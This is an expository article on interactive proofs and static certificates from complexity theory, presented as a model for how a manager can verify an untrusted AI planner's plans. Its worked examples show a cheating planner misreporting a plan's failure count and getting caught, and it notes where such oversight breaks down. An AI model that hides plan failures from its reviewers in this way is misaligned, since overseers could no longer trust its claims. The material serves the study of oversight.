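# Interactive proofs versus static certificates as a model of plan review

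## Plans, certificates and interactive proofs

A person who reviews an AI system's plan has to accept or reject something they could not have produced. Broadly, either the planner can write out its case for the reviewer to read, or the reviewer can question the planner, choosing each question in light of the last answer. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, has an exact version of this choice. Since 1985, its researchers have compared what a weak party can check by reading a proof with what it can check by asking questions, when the other party is far more powerful and may be cheating. Their results are theorems about mathematical claims, and how far they apply to real plans is disputed.

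The definitions all use the same example. An AI planner has drawn up a plan to move a hospital into a new building over a single weekend, and a manager has to sign it off.

### The two parties and the rules between them

The *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim and argues for it. Here it is the AI planner, which might claim that no patient on a ventilator will be without power during the move. The *verifier* is the weak party that decides whether to accept the claim. Here it is the manager, or a program the manager trusts, such as one that checks the timetable for clashes.

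A *static certificate* is a document of manageable length, fixed before the review, that the verifier checks without asking questions. The full timetable, listing every patient, lift and porter, could be a certificate for the claim that the move can finish by Sunday night. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier can make random choices, questions the prover over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects. The manager might roll dice to pick a floor, ask what happens under the plan if the lifts on that floor fail, and roll again to choose which detail of the answer to probe.

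A procedure in which the verifier rolls dice and asks questions is an interactive proof only if it has two properties, and someone has to prove that it has them. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when an honest prover defends it. If the ventilator claim is true and the planner answers properly, the manager should sign. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small stated probability, whatever the prover does. If some ventilator will lose power, the manager should sign with at most that probability, however the planner answers.

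Textbooks usually set the two probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. The exact values hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the procedure. Theorists can convert any interactive proof into one in which an honest prover always succeeds. If the verifier then runs it 20 times with fresh randomness and accepts only if every run passes, it accepts a false claim with probability at most (1/3)^20, which is less than one in three billion. This probability depends only on the verifier's random choices, whereas the chance that an accepted plan is bad also depends on how often the planner submits bad plans.

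An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat polynomial-time algorithms as the ones a weak verifier can run. Checking every pair of patient transfers for a clash takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of transfers roughly quadruples the work. Trying every combination of possible mishaps takes longer than polynomial time, because each added mishap doubles the number of combinations. With 40 possible mishaps, there are 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

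An *oracle* is a black box that answers questions but whose inner workings no party can use. If the firm that built the new lifts lets both the planner and the manager run its simulator but keeps the code secret, the simulator is an oracle for both of them. AI oversight researchers often model human judgement as an oracle too.

### What the model takes for granted

Unless a result states otherwise, the model comes with these default assumptions:

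- **A fixed and precise claim.** Both parties know before the review exactly which statement is at issue, for instance that the timetable meets its goal in a given model of the building. "The plan is good" does not qualify.
- **A verifier that runs its checks without error.** The guarantee covers a verifier that follows the procedure to the letter, not a manager who skips a check late on a Friday.
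- **Access to randomness.** The prover cannot predict the verifier's random choices. A prover that knew every question in advance could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the result would be just another static certificate.
- **An unbounded cheating prover.** There is no limit on the computing power or the strategy of a prover that defends a false claim.
- **An honest prover able to answer.** A prover that defends a true claim can work out the correct reply to anything the procedure allows the verifier to ask.

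Nothing on the list concerns the prover's motives, which is much of why the model appeals to people who expect to depend on AI systems they have no good reason to trust.

### Five questions about a plan

How much help a reviewer needs from the planner depends on the question. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes, and the five relevant here each match a question a manager might want answered.

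| Class | Question about the plan | What defines the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Does this written plan reach its goal in a given model? | A program can find the answer in polynomial time, without help |
| NP | Is there a plan of at most k steps? | Every yes-answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | Does no combination of events make the plan fail? | Every no-answer has such a certificate |
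| #P (read "sharp P") | In how many combinations of events does the plan fail? | The answer is the number of valid certificates for a question in NP |
| PSPACE | Is there a good response to every later event? | A program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

The manager does not need the planner to answer the question in P. A program starts from the initial situation, applies the steps in order, checks that each step is possible when reached, and examines the final situation.

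The question in NP is harder to answer but no harder to check, because the plan itself is the certificate. It belongs in NP only when k is small enough for the planner to write the plan out in full. If the question states k as a numeral, 31 digits are enough to ask about plans of 10^30 steps, which nobody could write down or read.

For coNP claims, the advantage passes to the critic. Anyone who finds a fatal combination (the east lift fails, the generator is late, two porters are ill) can give it to the manager, who can check it in minutes. A planner who claims that no fatal combination exists has nothing comparable to provide, since a list of all 1.1 trillion combinations and their outcomes would be unmanageably long. Some plans do have a short safety argument, but nobody has found a form of short certificate that works for every true claim of this kind.

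Counting a plan's failures is at least as hard as ruling them out, because the plan is safe exactly when the count is zero. A manager willing to accept some risk would still want the count.

In the PSPACE question, events alternate with the planner's responses, and the right response on the tenth day may depend on everything before it. With one yes-or-no event a day for 30 days, a complete playbook would have to cover 2^30 histories, a little over a billion. A program can still answer the question with modest memory, because it can explore one history at a time and reuse the same memory for the next.

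### Plans too long to write down

PSPACE also arises in deciding whether any plan exists at all. Bylander (1994) studied this problem for classical planning in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. STRIPS, an early formalism named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, describes a situation as a list of conditions, each true or false. An operator (a possible action) has preconditions that must hold before it can be applied and postconditions that hold afterwards. The planner knows the starting situation completely, and every operator has a certain effect. Bylander proved that even under these assumptions, deciding whether some sequence of operators reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a program can translate any other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time.

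The difficulty comes from the length of plans. For example, a puzzle might have a row of switches that all start off and must all be turned on. Each switch has one operator, which can be used only when that switch is off and every earlier switch is on. The operator turns its switch on and all the earlier ones off. Exactly one operator is available at each step, so the row counts upwards in binary. Three switches take seven steps, and fifty take 2^50 − 1, or about 1.1 quadrillion, although the description of the puzzle fits on a page or two.

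Bylander's argument that modest memory is enough relies on repeatedly halving the plan. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from situation A to situation B, a program tries every possible halfway situation M. It checks whether A can lead to M and M can lead to B, using at most N/2 steps in each case. It checks each half in the same way, until only single steps remain. The program has to remember only the halfway situations it is currently trying, one for each level of halving. For the fifty switches, that comes to about fifty levels with fifty bits each, or a few thousand bits in all. The running time is impractically long, but the definition of PSPACE puts no limit on time.

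The other half of the proof turns computations into planning problems. Bylander represented the contents of a computer's memory as conditions and each elementary move of the machine as an operator, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts. A general method for writing short certificates that a plan exists would therefore give short certificates for everything in PSPACE. Planning remains this hard even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. But if operators can only make conditions true and never undo them, no step needs repeating, so the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions, and the problem is in NP.

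A planning problem may have a short certificate even if its plans are long. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a restricted form of planning whose exact difficulty is still unknown. Even if some shortest plans were exponentially long, another kind of short certificate might exist. The plan for the switches, for example, is too long for anyone to read, but telling a reader that the row counts in binary is enough to convince them that the plan works. Bylander's theorem is also about the worst case over all planning problems, so a real hospital move may well have a plan that fits in a binder.

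### A gap that nobody has proved

Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try all the possible certificates one after another, reusing the same memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, but this is unproven. The problems a verifier can check by questioning a prover are exactly those in PSPACE. If NP and PSPACE were equal, every claim that a verifier can check by questioning would also have a short certificate, and questioning would have no formal advantage.

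A proof of the gap does not look close. It would show that P differs from PSPACE, which Bylander listed as unproved in 1994 and which is still unproved. The better-known question of whether P equals NP is also open, and the available tools are weak. One way to separate P from NP would be to show that some function in NP needs circuits (networks of elementary logic gates) of more than polynomial size. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has shown that any function in NP needs circuits whose size grows even slightly faster than linearly with the length of the input.

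In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, published AI-generated refutations of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n·log log n/√(log n). This is only slightly slower than n itself, so the running time is still very far from polynomial. Fortnow also notes that the method gives nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

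The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the best version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A weaker conjecture may also partly replace ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 remains plausible. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above zero.

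None of this bears directly on NP versus PSPACE, which is a question about which claims have short certificates. The refutation is about how long it takes to find a solution. Even a proof that P equals NP would leave open whether PSPACE is larger. Expert opinion on whether P equals NP has barely moved. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the refutation lowered his confidence that the two differ, from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), still believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to live to see a proof.

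### From 1985 to 1990

Two groups developed interactive proofs independently and presented them at the same conference in 1985. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed a proof in which the recipient "must actively ask questions" and accepts a very small chance of error. Their verifier keeps its coin flips secret, while László Babai's verifier, called Arthur, shows them to a prover called Merlin. Babai's later history of the subject, *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted" and Arthur as reasonable but impatient. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that secret coins add almost nothing, since a verifier with public coins can check the same claims with two extra rounds.

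Researchers discovered the extent of the method over a few weeks at the end of 1989, communicating largely by e-mail. The dates here come from *the speed of communication* (2012), a blog post on the episode. On 27 November Noam Nisan told a few colleagues that a verifier could check the permanent, a matrix quantity as hard to compute as anything in #P, by questioning several provers kept apart from one another. Fortnow began looking for a way to use only one prover. On 13 December he announced that he, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Nisan had found one, and that their method covered coNP and a hierarchy of classes above it. Adi Shamir almost at once extended the technique to show that a verifier with a single untrusted prover can check every problem in PSPACE.

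## The case for questioning the planner

Nobody has found a general form of short certificate for the coNP, counting and PSPACE questions about a plan. But a manager can check claims of all three kinds by asking the planner randomly chosen questions, and will catch a false claim almost every time. The protocols are simple enough to work through by hand on small examples.

### Two diagrams that may be the same

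Suppose the old and new hospital buildings each have a wiring diagram with 30 unlabelled junctions, and the planner claims that the two layouts differ, meaning that no way of matching the junctions of one diagram to those of the other makes all the cables line up. Mathematicians call such diagrams graphs, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if such a matching exists.

If the layouts were the same, the planner could prove it by writing the matching down. A difference can be much harder to prove. Sometimes it is easy, as when one diagram has a junction with nine cables and the other does not. Otherwise, the obvious method is to try all 30! (about 2.7 × 10^32) matchings. *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have neither found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem nor proved it as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

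Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed how a verifier can check the difference by asking questions. One round goes like this:

1. The manager secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two diagrams.
2. The manager redraws that diagram with its junctions in a random order.
3. The manager shows the planner the new drawing and asks which diagram it came from.

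If the two diagrams have different layouts, the drawing matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful planner always answers correctly. If the layouts are the same, each possible drawing is equally likely to come from either diagram. The drawing then contains no information about the coin, so the planner is right half the time, however much computing power it has. If the test is repeated k times, with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle each time, a false claim that the layouts differ survives with probability 2^-k, which is about one in a million for k = 20.

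The manager already knows the right answer to every question, so the planner's answers show that the layouts differ but not how. Goldreich and colleagues studied this property, called *zero knowledge*, and gave a version of the proof that preserves it even when the verifier breaks the rules. The property has both advantages and drawbacks for plan review, because a manager can be justifiably certain of a claim and still have no idea why it is true.

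The coin is essential. Goldreich and colleagues note that a verifier without randomness can check only problems in NP, however many questions it asks.

Alone, this example is fairly weak evidence for the power of questioning, because someone may yet find a short certificate for every pair of graphs that differ, or a fast algorithm that makes the planner unnecessary. For several years, theorists thought the method could do little more than examples like this. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) describes the field's general belief that interactive proofs reached little beyond NP, and that the hardest coNP problems had none. The paper's technique showed that this belief was wrong.

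### Counting the failures of a small plan

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum over exponentially many cases by asking a few random questions. Lund and colleagues first used it on the permanent. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then adapted it to the form a manager needs, which counts the cases in which a logical formula is true.

Consider a plan with three uncertainties. Let x1 be 1 if the east lift fails and 0 if it works. In the same way, x2 records whether the generator is late, and x3 whether two porters are ill. The plan fails when the lift fails and at least one of the other two things happens. The planner claims that 3 of the 8 possible cases are failures. (A manager could simply list eight cases, of course. The example is small so that every number is easy to follow.)

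To begin, the manager turns the failure condition into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes the product ab, "not A" becomes 1 − a, and "A or B" becomes a + b − ab. This gives the failure polynomial

F(x1, x2, x3) = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3),

which equals 1 in each case where the plan fails and 0 in each case where it works. The planner's claim is that the eight values of F add up to 3.

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For example, 98 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 93. The manager can now work out F at points that are not real cases, such as (5, 7, 11). The protocol gets its power from these points, even though a value of 5 has no meaning for whether a lift fails.

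In the first round, the planner adds up F over the four combinations of x2 and x3 and leaves x1 as an unknown, X. An honest planner reports 3X. The manager checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 0 and 3, add up to the claimed total of 3. The manager then draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and substitutes it for X to get 15. The planner now has to defend a smaller claim, that the four remaining values of F add up to 15 when x1 is 5. Each later round removes another variable in the same way.

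| Round | Honest message | Manager's check | Random number | New running value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3X | 0 + 3 = 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5(X + 1) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 7 | 40 |
| 3 | 5(7 − 6X) | 35 + 5 = 40 | 11 | 93 |

The last running value is 5(7 − 66) = −295, which is 93 modulo 97. No unknowns remain, so the manager can compute F(5, 7, 11) = 5(7 + 11 − 77) = −295 without help. The values match, so the manager accepts. The manager has evaluated the failure polynomial only once, at a point that corresponds to no real case.

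### A planner that hides a failure

Now suppose the planner claims only 2 failures. The true message, 3X, would fail the first check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The planner sends 2X instead, which passes because 0 + 2 = 2. The manager then draws 5 and gets 10, but the true value is 15, so the planner now has another false claim to defend.

The planner can carry on in the same way. In the second round it might send 4X + 3, which is 3 at 0 and 7 at 1, for a sum of 10. At the random number 7 this gives 31, but the true value is 40. In the third round it might send X + 15, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 31. At the random number 11 this gives 26. The manager works out F(5, 7, 11), gets 93 instead of 26, and rejects.

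A cheating planner can succeed only if the manager happens to draw a lucky number. In the first round, that number was 0, because the lines 2X and 3X meet only at X = 0. If the manager had drawn it, the running value would have been correct, and the planner could have answered honestly from then on. The lucky number was 95 in the second round and 82 in the third. A different lie would have had different lucky numbers, but never more than one in each round, because two different straight lines meet at most once. Over three rounds, the planner's chance of success is at most 3/97, or about 3.1%.

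The manager must also require every message to be a straight line. If the planner could send a polynomial of any degree, it could choose one that agrees with 3X everywhere except at 0 and 1, where its values add up to 2. The manager would then miss the lie for 95 of the 97 possible random numbers.

The manager can make the error as small as they like by using a larger prime. With 2^61 − 1, a prime of about 2.3 × 10^18, the error bound falls from 3/97 to about 1.3 × 10^-18. The protocol still takes three rounds, and the only extra work is arithmetic on numbers of up to 19 digits.

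### From eight cases to a trillion

A plan with n uncertainties has 2^n cases, but the protocol needs only n rounds. In larger plans the messages may be curves, because a formula that mentions a variable several times can give a polynomial with higher powers of it. If no variable has a power above d, each message has at most d + 1 numbers. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so with a prime p the total error is at most nd/p. The prime should also be larger than the number of cases, because otherwise a false count could differ from the true one by a multiple of p and look correct.

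For the plan with 40 possible mishaps and 1.1 trillion cases, the planner sends at most 440 numbers in 40 rounds if each mishap appears at most ten times in the failure formula. With arithmetic modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the manager accepts a false count with probability below 2 × 10^-16. An honest planner still has to compute the enormous sums, but the manager does not.

Spot checks do far worse. Suppose exactly one of the 1.1 trillion cases is a failure and the planner claims there are none. A manager who tests a million cases at random has only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The sumcheck protocol catches the same false claim almost every time, because changing even one real case changes the polynomial at nearly all the points that are not real cases. Ordinary questions about what happens if the lift fails or the generator is late are still spot checks, and they have no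 comparable guarantee because they lack the algebra behind the protocol.

A claim of zero failures is a coNP claim, so the protocol covers that whole class. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the example of proving that a network has no route that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route by trial and error could take exponentially long, but the planner can prove to a verifier that the number of such routes is zero.

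If a hospital has 20 porters, 20 jobs and a table of who can do which job, the permanent of the table is the number of ways to fill every job with a different porter. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the manager replaces a claim about one table with claims about smaller tables, then repeatedly merges two claims into one at a random point. For 20 porters this takes 190 merges, and the probability that a false count goes undetected is below 4 × 10^-15.

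In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved part of the gap between checking the permanent and computing it. Their result concerns circuits that only add and multiply. As Aaronson explains, no such circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent. A manager can therefore check, with a planner's help, a quantity that no reasonably small circuit of this kind could compute. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proofs show that nobody can compute the permanent in polynomial time, which overstates the result, because an algorithm can do more with numbers than add and multiply them. The proofs also don't rule out short certificates for the permanent.

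Larger plans probably need more rounds of questions, so a manager probably can't settle every plan, however large, in five rounds. Lund and colleagues could cut the number of rounds by any constant factor, but they point out that a fixed number is unlikely to be enough for every coNP claim. Their reason involves the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes in which each level allows one more switch between "for some" and "for every". If a fixed number of rounds were enough, all the classes above a certain level would be equal, which few theorists believe.

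### Plans with a response to every event

Sumcheck handles counting, but to check that the planner has a good response to every later event, the manager needs a formula that alternates: for every event on day one there is some response such that for every event on day two there is some response, and so on. Shamir showed how to check such formulas by adding a step to sumcheck, and that step is easy to see in the small plan.

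Suppose the manager asks in which situations the plan fails whether or not the porters are ill. The manager handles "every value of x3" by multiplying the value of F at x3 = 0, which is x1x2, by its value at x3 = 1, which is x1. The product, x1²x2, is correct in real cases because it equals 1 exactly when the lift fails and the generator is late. For "some value of x3", the manager would combine the two values, a and b, as a + b − ab. After the manager has done this for every variable, the result is 1 if the whole statement is true and 0 if it is false.

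F contains x1 only to the first power, but a single "for every" doubled that to x1². Sixty such steps could raise the power to 2^60, giving a polynomial with too many coefficients for any planner to send or any manager to read. The manager can avoid this by replacing x1² with x1, because the two are equal when x1 is 0 or 1, as it is in every real case. More generally, the manager can replace any polynomial G(x) with the straight line through its values at 0 and 1, which is (1 − x)G(0) + xG(1). Shamir's original proof kept the powers low with dummy variables. Alexander Shen later introduced this simpler method, known as *degree reduction*.

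Each replacement needs its own round of questioning. Suppose the running claim is that the reduced polynomial x1x2 has the value 35 at x1 = 5 and x2 = 7:

- **Undoing the reduction.** The planner sends the polynomial as it was before the reduction, which with x2 = 7 is 7X². The manager checks that (1 − 5) × 0 + 5 × 7 = 35. The manager then draws a new value for x1, say 20, and gets 7 × 400 = 2800, or 84 modulo 97.
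- **Undoing "for every".** The planner sends F with x1 = 20 and x2 = 7, which is 20(7 − 6X). The manager multiplies its values at 0 and 1, where sumcheck would add them. The result is 140 × 20 = 2800, which is 84 again.
- **The last comparison.** The manager draws 11 for x3, which turns the planner's message into 81, and confirms that F(20, 7, 11) is also 81.

A month-long plan with one yes-or-no event and one yes-or-no response each day has 60 variables. The protocol takes 60 rounds for the variables and at most 1,830 for the reductions, so fewer than 2,000 in total. This would be tedious by hand, but a program could do the manager's part almost instantly.

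These formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, including whether a plan exists, which Bylander's halving argument shows how to write. A plan of at most N steps leads from A to B if, for *some* halfway situation M, *every* half (A to M and M to B) has a plan of at most N/2 steps. Writing this out level by level gives a formula of manageable length, even for the puzzle with fifty switches. The planner can therefore prove that the puzzle has a solution without anyone reading all the steps. If the manager also wants to know whether the planner's first move is good, the planner can prove that a solution still exists after it.

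### Why one planner can take a reviewer no further

PSPACE is also the limit of what a verifier can check by questioning. In any questioning procedure, even one that nobody has invented yet, the verifier works in polynomial time, so the conversation has at most polynomial length. A program can then explore the tree of possible conversations and work out the best chance that any prover has of getting the claim accepted. When the prover speaks, the program takes the reply that gives the highest chance, and when the verifier speaks, it averages over the verifier's random choices.

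The tree of possible exchanges between the verifier and the prover is exponentially large, but a program can explore one branch at a time and reuse its memory to compute the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. Mennicke (2026) starts the proof in *Complexity Theory* from this same maximum. It is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false, so the program can decide the claim with a polynomial amount of memory. Any claim that one prover can establish by interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE, even if the verifier keeps its coin flips secret or asks cleverer questions.

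Some questions about plans seem to lie beyond the limit of polynomial memory. Chess on an n by n board, with no limit on the number of moves, provably takes exponential time, and most theorists doubt that polynomial memory is enough for it. Questions about a plan against an opponent can be equally hard when the plan has no deadline. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a verifier can check more, probably much more, by questioning two provers who cannot communicate.

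### Proposals for AI plans

In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Stephan Wäldchen proposes using the theorem for plan review. Wäldchen asks whether a powerful and possibly adversarial AI can convince a human auditor that its plan is valid, even in a complex environment. The paper starts from mathematics, where this is already possible. An AI can write a proof as a chain of small steps and name the rule that permits each one, and a checker can confirm the steps separately.

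Real plans are more difficult, and Wäldchen gives four reasons:

- Most events do not have a certain outcome.
- The world contains other intelligent agents, including the AI itself.
- The AI may have a more accurate model of the world than the auditor.
- Nobody knows how far ahead the model should look.

Wäldchen sees a way to handle uncertain outcomes and other agents, and sets the remaining two difficulties aside by assuming that everyone knows exactly how the environment works and cares only about the result up to some finite time T. The plan then becomes a strategy in a game of limited length. Deciding who can win such games is PSPACE-complete, so short certificates probably do not exist in general, but interactive proofs do. A formula describes the starting position, the legal moves and the winning condition, and the AI defends its claim as in Shamir's protocol.

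The more original part of the proposal is a link to how AI systems learn to play games. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the *Bellman equation* relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow it. When the only reward is for winning at the end, a position is worth as much as the best position the player can move to. Wäldchen replaces "the best of x and y" with the arithmetic "or", x + y − xy. The two rules agree if every position is worth either 0 or 1. A game with rewards along the way also fits if the designer redefines winning as reaching a certain total reward.

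For numbers other than 0 and 1, the rules give different results. The larger of 5 and 7 is 7, but 5 + 7 − 35 is −23. An AI that plays perfectly on real boards may therefore be unable to answer any of the protocol's questions, since nearly all of them are about boards that cannot exist. To address this, Wäldchen's planned experiment would first train a neural network to predict whether a player can still win a simple game such as noughts and crosses, Connect Four or Hex. It would then train the network to predict the polynomials that the protocol asks for, given the random numbers so far, and measure how often it passes the checks.

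Wäldchen considers three designs for the network and finds none fully satisfactory. A standard network would have to learn to multiply polynomials. A network built from squaring operations would produce polynomials of exponentially high degree. Tensor networks, a different kind of model that can represent very large polynomials of limited degree, would depart from the usual approach to deep learning. The proposal also leaves open whether the method can tolerate an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, and how to extend it to games of chance. Wäldchen is optimistic mainly because a more capable AI should find the algebra easier, even as its plans become more complicated.

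Software verification is closer to a working system. A *model checker* is a program that decides whether a model of a system has a given property, such as that power can always be restored. Many model checkers store their calculations as binary decision diagrams, compact charts of how the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on its inputs. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) gives an interactive protocol for algorithms that use these diagrams. During the protocol, the verifier may hold two claims about the same polynomial at different points. It asks the prover for the polynomial twice, checks each answer against the corresponding claim, and then draws one random number at which both answers must agree. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that can certify its results interactively. It handles properties about the possible futures of a system, so it comes closest so far to checking plans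 in this way, although its models are precise descriptions written for a computer.

Other researchers want to extend the idea to AI systems in general. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), both the prover and the verifier are neural networks, which brings the method closer to everyday AI but gives up the theorem's fixed, exact verifier. The paper acknowledges a gap between the theory and its implementation and attempts to narrow it. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, and Orr Paradise included IP = PSPACE in a lecture on language models at MIT in March 2026. The lecture notes, *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), connect the theorem with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Self-proving models are trained to convince a verifier that their answers are correct.

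The most ambitious claim comes from Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*. Carlson worries about a rapid succession of AI systems, each far more capable than the last, and suggests that probabilistic proofs are the fundamental method for proving that such systems are safe and share human values. The theorem suits a weak verifier facing a much stronger prover, but it applies only to a claim written as a precise formula, and nobody has such a formula for human values.

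### What the theorem guarantees

Every problem in PSPACE has a sound and complete questioning procedure that runs in polynomial time. A planner that correctly defends a true claim always succeeds, and the manager can set the limit on a cheating planner's chance of success as low as they like.

The manager learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The claim may be false, or the planner may have made a mistake while defending a true one. The manager can ask the planner to prove that the claim is false, because the negation of a PSPACE claim is also in PSPACE. If the planner can prove neither, the manager knows the planner is at fault but still does not know whether the claim is true.

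The guarantee depends on the model's default assumptions, including that an honest planner can work out the answers. In the small plan, a planner that knew each random number in advance could have chosen a false answer to fit it. A manager who skipped the final comparison would have accepted the claim of 2 failures.

For that final comparison, the manager has to evaluate the failure polynomial at a point such as (5, 7, 11), which requires an explicit formula for the failure condition. This requirement matters a good deal for plans that people judge by experience. If the condition is available only through an oracle, such as the lift company's secret simulator or the manager's own judgement, the manager can learn whether the plan fails when the lift breaks and the generator is late, but not the polynomial's value when the lift variable is 5.

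This weakness extends beyond one protocol. Lund and colleagues state that their result does not relativise, because Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already constructed an oracle with which some coNP claims have no interactive proof. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports a stronger example by Adam Bouland and four colleagues, an oracle with which even some problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently have no interactive proof. Without an oracle, all such problems have one. A manager who can recognise a bad outcome but cannot write down what makes it bad therefore does not get the guarantee of IP = PSPACE.

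## The case for a written certificate

A manager who works through a fixed list of questions may as well ask for the answers in writing. Written answers are enough to check many claims about plans. Planning researchers have built certificates for several of these claims, and theorists have found ways to replace some of the interaction with a document.

### Checking a plan by running it

A written plan of ordinary length serves as its own certificate, because a program called a validator can run it in the model. Researchers routinely check plans this way. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that some validators have been mathematically proved correct, so the manager only has to trust a small program, not the planner. Checking the plan by eye is a poor substitute, because the standard planning language has intricate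 rules.

A short plan can be hard to check if it contains a loop. For the row of fifty switches, "keep flipping the only switch that will move" is a complete plan, but running it takes 1.1 quadrillion steps. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that problems about short looping plans can be as hard as anything in PSPACE, even when there is only one action to repeat.

Uncertainty also makes short plans harder to check. If nobody knows exactly how the move will start or what some actions will do, the plan has to work in every possible case. According to *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026), this raises the planning problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP, even for plans of ordinary length.

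### Proving that no plan exists

Suppose the hospital has one portable generator, and the planner asks to close an intensive care unit for an hour. The planner claims that no sequence of permitted actions can put the generator in both buildings at once. The manager wants evidence before agreeing.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, designed certificates for claims like this. Each certificate describes a set of situations with three properties:

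- The set contains the starting situation.
- It contains no situation in which the goal holds.
- No action leads from a situation in the set to one outside it.

Every sequence of actions then starts inside the set and stays there, so it never reaches the goal. The set could be all the situations in which the generator is in exactly one building. If forty other conditions can each be true or false, the set has 2.2 trillion members, but it can be described in one line. The checking program goes through the actions, not the situations. Moving a patient does not affect the generator, and moving the generator takes it out of one building and puts it in the other, so it is still in exactly one.

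Whenever no plan exists, such a set does exist, because the set of situations reachable from the start has all three properties. But those situations may have no pattern that allows a short description. The checker of Eriksson and colleagues runs in time polynomial in the certificate's length, so an enormous certificate can still take a long time to check. A planner can sometimes help by splitting the set into pieces that the checker can examine a few at a time.

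Proving that no plan exists is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so no format can give short certificates in every case unless NP equals PSPACE. Wang and Abdulaziz describe the worst case as exponential, although a gap between NP and PSPACE would rule out only certificates of polynomial length. They add that carefully designed certificates, such as those of Eriksson and colleagues, can stay short for large classes of problems.

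Eriksson and colleagues tested their certificates on 702 problems with no solution. With one search method, an ordinary planner proved 212 unsolvable within half an hour. A version that also wrote certificates proved 136, and a separate checker confirmed 123 of those within four hours. With another method, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. This was a first attempt with unoptimised software, and when the checker failed, it had run out of time or memory.

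A real hospital move has actions that take time and overlap. Wang and Abdulaziz certify that a planning problem with such actions has no solution by translating it into a form an existing model checker can handle. An error in the translation would make the certificate worthless, so they proved the translation correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The model checker does not have to be proved correct, because a verified program checks its output.

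### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to show that a plan has the lowest possible cost. Its certificates describe situations paired with the cost of reaching them.

Suppose an ambulance has to move twelve patients, two at a time, and a planner returns a six-trip plan as optimal. The certificate could be the rule that the number of patients moved is at most twice the number of trips. The rule holds at the start, when both numbers are zero. Each trip moves at most two patients, so no trip can break it. Moving all twelve patients therefore takes at least six trips. A validator confirms that the six-trip plan works, and the certificate proves that no plan with fewer trips can.

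Few certificates are this short. Dold and colleagues' planner writes its certificate as it searches, with an entry for every situation it explores, so a search through a billion situations produces at least a billion entries. Writing the certificate increases the running time by only a constant factor if the planner's methods for estimating remaining costs can record their reasoning within the same limit.

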